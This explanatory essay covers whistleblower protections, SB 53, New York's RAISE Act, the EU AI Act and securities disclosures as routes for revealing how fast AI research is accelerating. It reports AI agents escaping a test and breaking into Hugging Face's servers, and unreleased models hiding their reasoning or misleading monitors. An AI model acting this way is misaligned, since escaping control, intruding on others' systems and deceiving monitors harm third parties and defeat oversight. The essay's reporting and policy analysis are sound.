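Employees who work with an unreleased model every day can often tell how fast the company's AI is improving, even when the gains come from a better training method that no satellite could detect. Telling outsiders usually breaks their contracts, which require them to keep technical information confidential. That normally includes internal test scores, so an employee who reveals one can lose their job and face a lawsuit.

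Staff at AI companies may have a lot of money at stake, because they are paid partly in shares. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report and said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares.

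### Which disclosures the law protects

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. Likewise, a company usually breaks no law by keeping quiet about the pace of AI progress, so an employee who speaks up has no offence to report.

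US federal law mostly follows this pattern. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from telling it about possible breaches of securities law. It also pays some whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. An employee could use this route if a company told investors that progress had stalled while its internal scores were climbing, but probably not if the company had said nothing.

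California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some employee warnings about dangers that aren't illegal. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken another part of SB 53. The law protects warnings to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. According to BillTrack50's summary, companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let staff report dangers anonymously and internally.

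But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices that the pace of progress has doubled is probably not covered, and nobody is covered for telling a journalist.

The European Union allows staff to disclose more. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU AI Act, and they may go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. They still need a breach to report, and most staff at the leading companies work in the United States.

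Some employees talk to journalists anyway, as more than two dozen people did for Mills's report on unreleased models. The need to stay anonymous probably makes their information less precise. If only 20 people have seen a particular score, quoting it could identify the source, while a phrase like "far more powerful" could have come from almost anyone. Leaks are therefore better at revealing that a secret model exists than at showing how fast models are improving.

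### The dismissals at OpenAI

News broke in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described an internal investigation into mishandled information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press (2026) reported both sides a week later in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

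Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

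Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share too much, and a company can use a vague confidentiality rule to remove someone it finds inconvenient. Neither side has said that the dispute concerned evidence about the pace of AI progress.

The dismissals could still make that evidence harder to get. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their case had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. An evaluator relies on documents and on frank answers from staff. If employees think a careless answer could end their careers, they will say less, and the evaluator's report will be less informative even if the company redacts nothing.

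SB 53 probably wouldn't protect employees in this position, because it doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators. A company could reduce the problem by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and having someone independent review any dismissal over such a conversation.

### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 also requires companies to report some things whether or not an employee speaks up. Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States and notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, even if the model isn't on sale.

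Most of what the public gets to read still depends on a model's release. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a developer must post a report on its website before making a new frontier model available to third parties, so it need not post one for a model it never makes available.

According to Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public can't request the summaries, because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law.

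These summaries can reveal that an unreleased model exists, but they don't have to include the company's rate of progress. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Progress twice as fast as last year's isn't such a risk in itself, so a company could leave it out of every quarterly summary and still be accurate.

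Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mills's sources described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or misled monitors. If those incidents were serious enough, the companies should already have reported them to California. The public would see only anonymous totals, in annual reports that start in 2027.

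The ban on misleading statements is narrow. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's August risk report left out that its speed-up might exceed a factor of two, but the report probably complied with the law. The sentence containing "not yet by a factor of 2" concerned the pace of progress and was close to Anthropic's best estimate, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

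SB 53 is stricter about redactions. The documents a company has to publish may omit trade secrets and information that would endanger security. But the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is closer to what the House of Commons committee requested than to what Anthropic gave the committee. The rule doesn't apply to METR's assessment, because no law required anyone to publish it.

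Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter the company more than the fine.

### New York, the EU and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That office could eventually build more expertise in AI than an emergency agency has. But the act doesn't require companies to report how fast their models are improving.

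The EU AI Act applies to models before their release, but mainly if the company plans to sell them in Europe. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission's AI Office can therefore learn about a model before customers do.

It is less clear whether the act covers a model that a company uses only for its own research. The act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. Its introductory text also suggests leaving out models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential for providing a product to others or affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that writes most of the code for a company's next product is essential to that product, and the company could reply that it is only doing research. Until a court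 or the Commission decides, a company could keep its best research model outside the act by never selling it.

The code of practice that accompanies the act comes closest to a duty to report the pace. Companies that sign it agree to sort their models into tiers by risk and to estimate when they will first have a model above the highest tier they have reached. They must send the estimate to the AI Office and explain the assumptions behind it. If a company changed its estimate from 2029 to 2027, officials would know that it expected faster progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks.

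No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to report how fast their AI is progressing. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress might also remove the state duties. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has passed neither. If it overrides SB 53 without enacting a similar rule on internal use, American officials will lose their only regular legal source of information about unreleased models.

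| Law | Does it reach unreleased models? | Must companies report the pace? | Who reads the reports? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | The state's emergency office, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes if the company plans to sell them in the EU, otherwise doubtful | Signatories forecast when they will reach the next risk tier | The EU's AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
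| US federal AI law | No such duty | No | Nobody | None |

The European fine is the only one in the table that rises with a company's revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

### What a company must tell investors

In November 2026, securities law produced the clearest official statement yet about the acceleration of AI research. A company that offers shares to the American public must first publish a document describing its business and main risks. Buyers can sue if the document misstated a material fact or left out one needed to avoid misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

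The duty is weaker once the shares are trading. A listed company reports every quarter and every year, and within four business days of certain events, such as bankruptcy. Faster AI progress isn't one of those events. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for pure silence, but they can sue if an omission made the company's statements misleading. A listed company can therefore often keep quiet about its pace, but if it discusses that pace, it has to be careful about what it leaves out.

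#### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic rewrote the relevant part of its filing twice in about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had occurred before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that Anthropic also added to the 2 November version that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress attributable to AI.

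On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. Its grounds were the company's "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for later models, not its observations of the models it already had. It also deleted its statement that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic hasn't explained the timing. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, which may have influenced the decision. Securities law would also have made it risky to keep the old wording, because a warning that something may happen soon can mislead investors if the company has already concluded that it has happened.

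To meet the threshold, the pace of progress must double, with AI as a main cause. As Zinner explains, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was therefore also telling investors that it expected its progress to keep speeding up.

The November version, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, was public on the SEC's website, but someone who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed the news. The day before, in a report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report's is about a single model and the filing's is about the trend. Zinner checked Anthropic's newsroom and policy page and found no separate announcement by 12 November.

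Anthropic gave investors a conclusion but little of the evidence for it. It didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Forecasts for future models were among the evidence it had removed from METR's assessment. A company can meet its duty to investors by describing a risk in general terms, but a government needs figures to set a speed limit on AI progress.

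A share sale also gives a company reasons to present its progress differently to different audiences. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October version as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, while playing down both the danger and the costs Anthropic would accept for safety. Investors like fast growth, so a company may readily tell them about rapid progress that it would describe more cautiously to a regulator.

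### Figures a regulator could require

A law that required companies to report their pace would have to specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues' proposal for tracking AI research automation is a useful starting point, because Chan and colleagues rate how feasible and how sensitive their 14 metrics are. A regulator could take four of them and, alongside each model's test scores, ask for the dates that METR used at Anthropic:

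| Figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's scores, and the date staff first used it | The pace, and the internal-external gap | Companies may tune models to the tests |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Better methods that leave no physical trace | It doesn't show how much the best score has risen |
| Share of computing power that goes to each activity | How much goes to AI agents doing research | Companies may classify the same work differently |
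| AI's part in major research decisions | Whether people still choose what to build | Staff may understate it |

The second figure would fill the largest gap left by satellite images. Suppose a company needed 100 units of computing power to reach a certain score last January, 50 units this January and 25 units by July. The first halving took a year and the second took six months, so its methods are improving twice as fast, even if it hasn't built anything new.

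The regulator would have to set the scale of the test, because some methods help more in larger training runs, and a company that wanted to look slow could report results from a small run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, and an older design. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a small run, and 26 times as efficient in one with 30 times the computing power.

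Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers what role AI played each time they decide to launch a large training run or divide computing power between teams. AI might have drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues rate the answers as highly sensitive because they would expose a company's strategy, so a regulator should probably keep them confidential.

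The share of research spending that goes to computing power rather than people can rise because AI is replacing researchers, which is why Chan and colleagues include it, or because computing power has become more expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. If some of that went to research, the share would have risen even if AI had taken over no extra work.

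A regulator could also require companies to report pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have published voluntarily. According to Kaplan, it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, so it would give an early warning. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and hold back at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. To compare companies fairly, a regulator would need to test all their models on the same private text.

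If a regulator published only industry-wide averages, a slow company could still tell that it was behind. If four companies improved twice as fast as last year on average, one that improved 1.4 times as fast could work out that the other three averaged 2.2 times. But the public would also learn the average, which is the useful part for most people.

### What would stay hidden

Anonymous sources are the most likely to expose a secret model, because many employees have to use it before it is of much value to the company. The model might also appear in California's quarterly summaries, but only officials would see it there. Securities law is better at correcting understated wording, as long as the company is selling shares and has already raised the subject. It is also the best protection against a false claim that progress has levelled off, because an employee could legally report the claim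 to the SEC and might receive a reward.

None of these routes reveals the rate of progress well. An employee may feel that progress is faster without knowing by how much. Such impressions can also be far from the company's overall pace, as they were for the staff at Anthropic who said AI made them 12 times faster. Companies that report their internal use to officials don't have to include growth rates, and a duty to report them would work only if companies also had to measure them.

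If a government classified the pace of AI progress, employees could still complain to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but those bodies might also have to keep it secret.

Whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as AI takes over research. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any month, a secret known to 50 people has about a 95% chance of leaking within six months. If AI does most of the research and only five people need to know, the chance falls to about 26%. A legal duty to report on fixed dates doesn't depend on how many people know, but lawmakers would need to pass it while enough people still know about the acceleration for someone to tell them.
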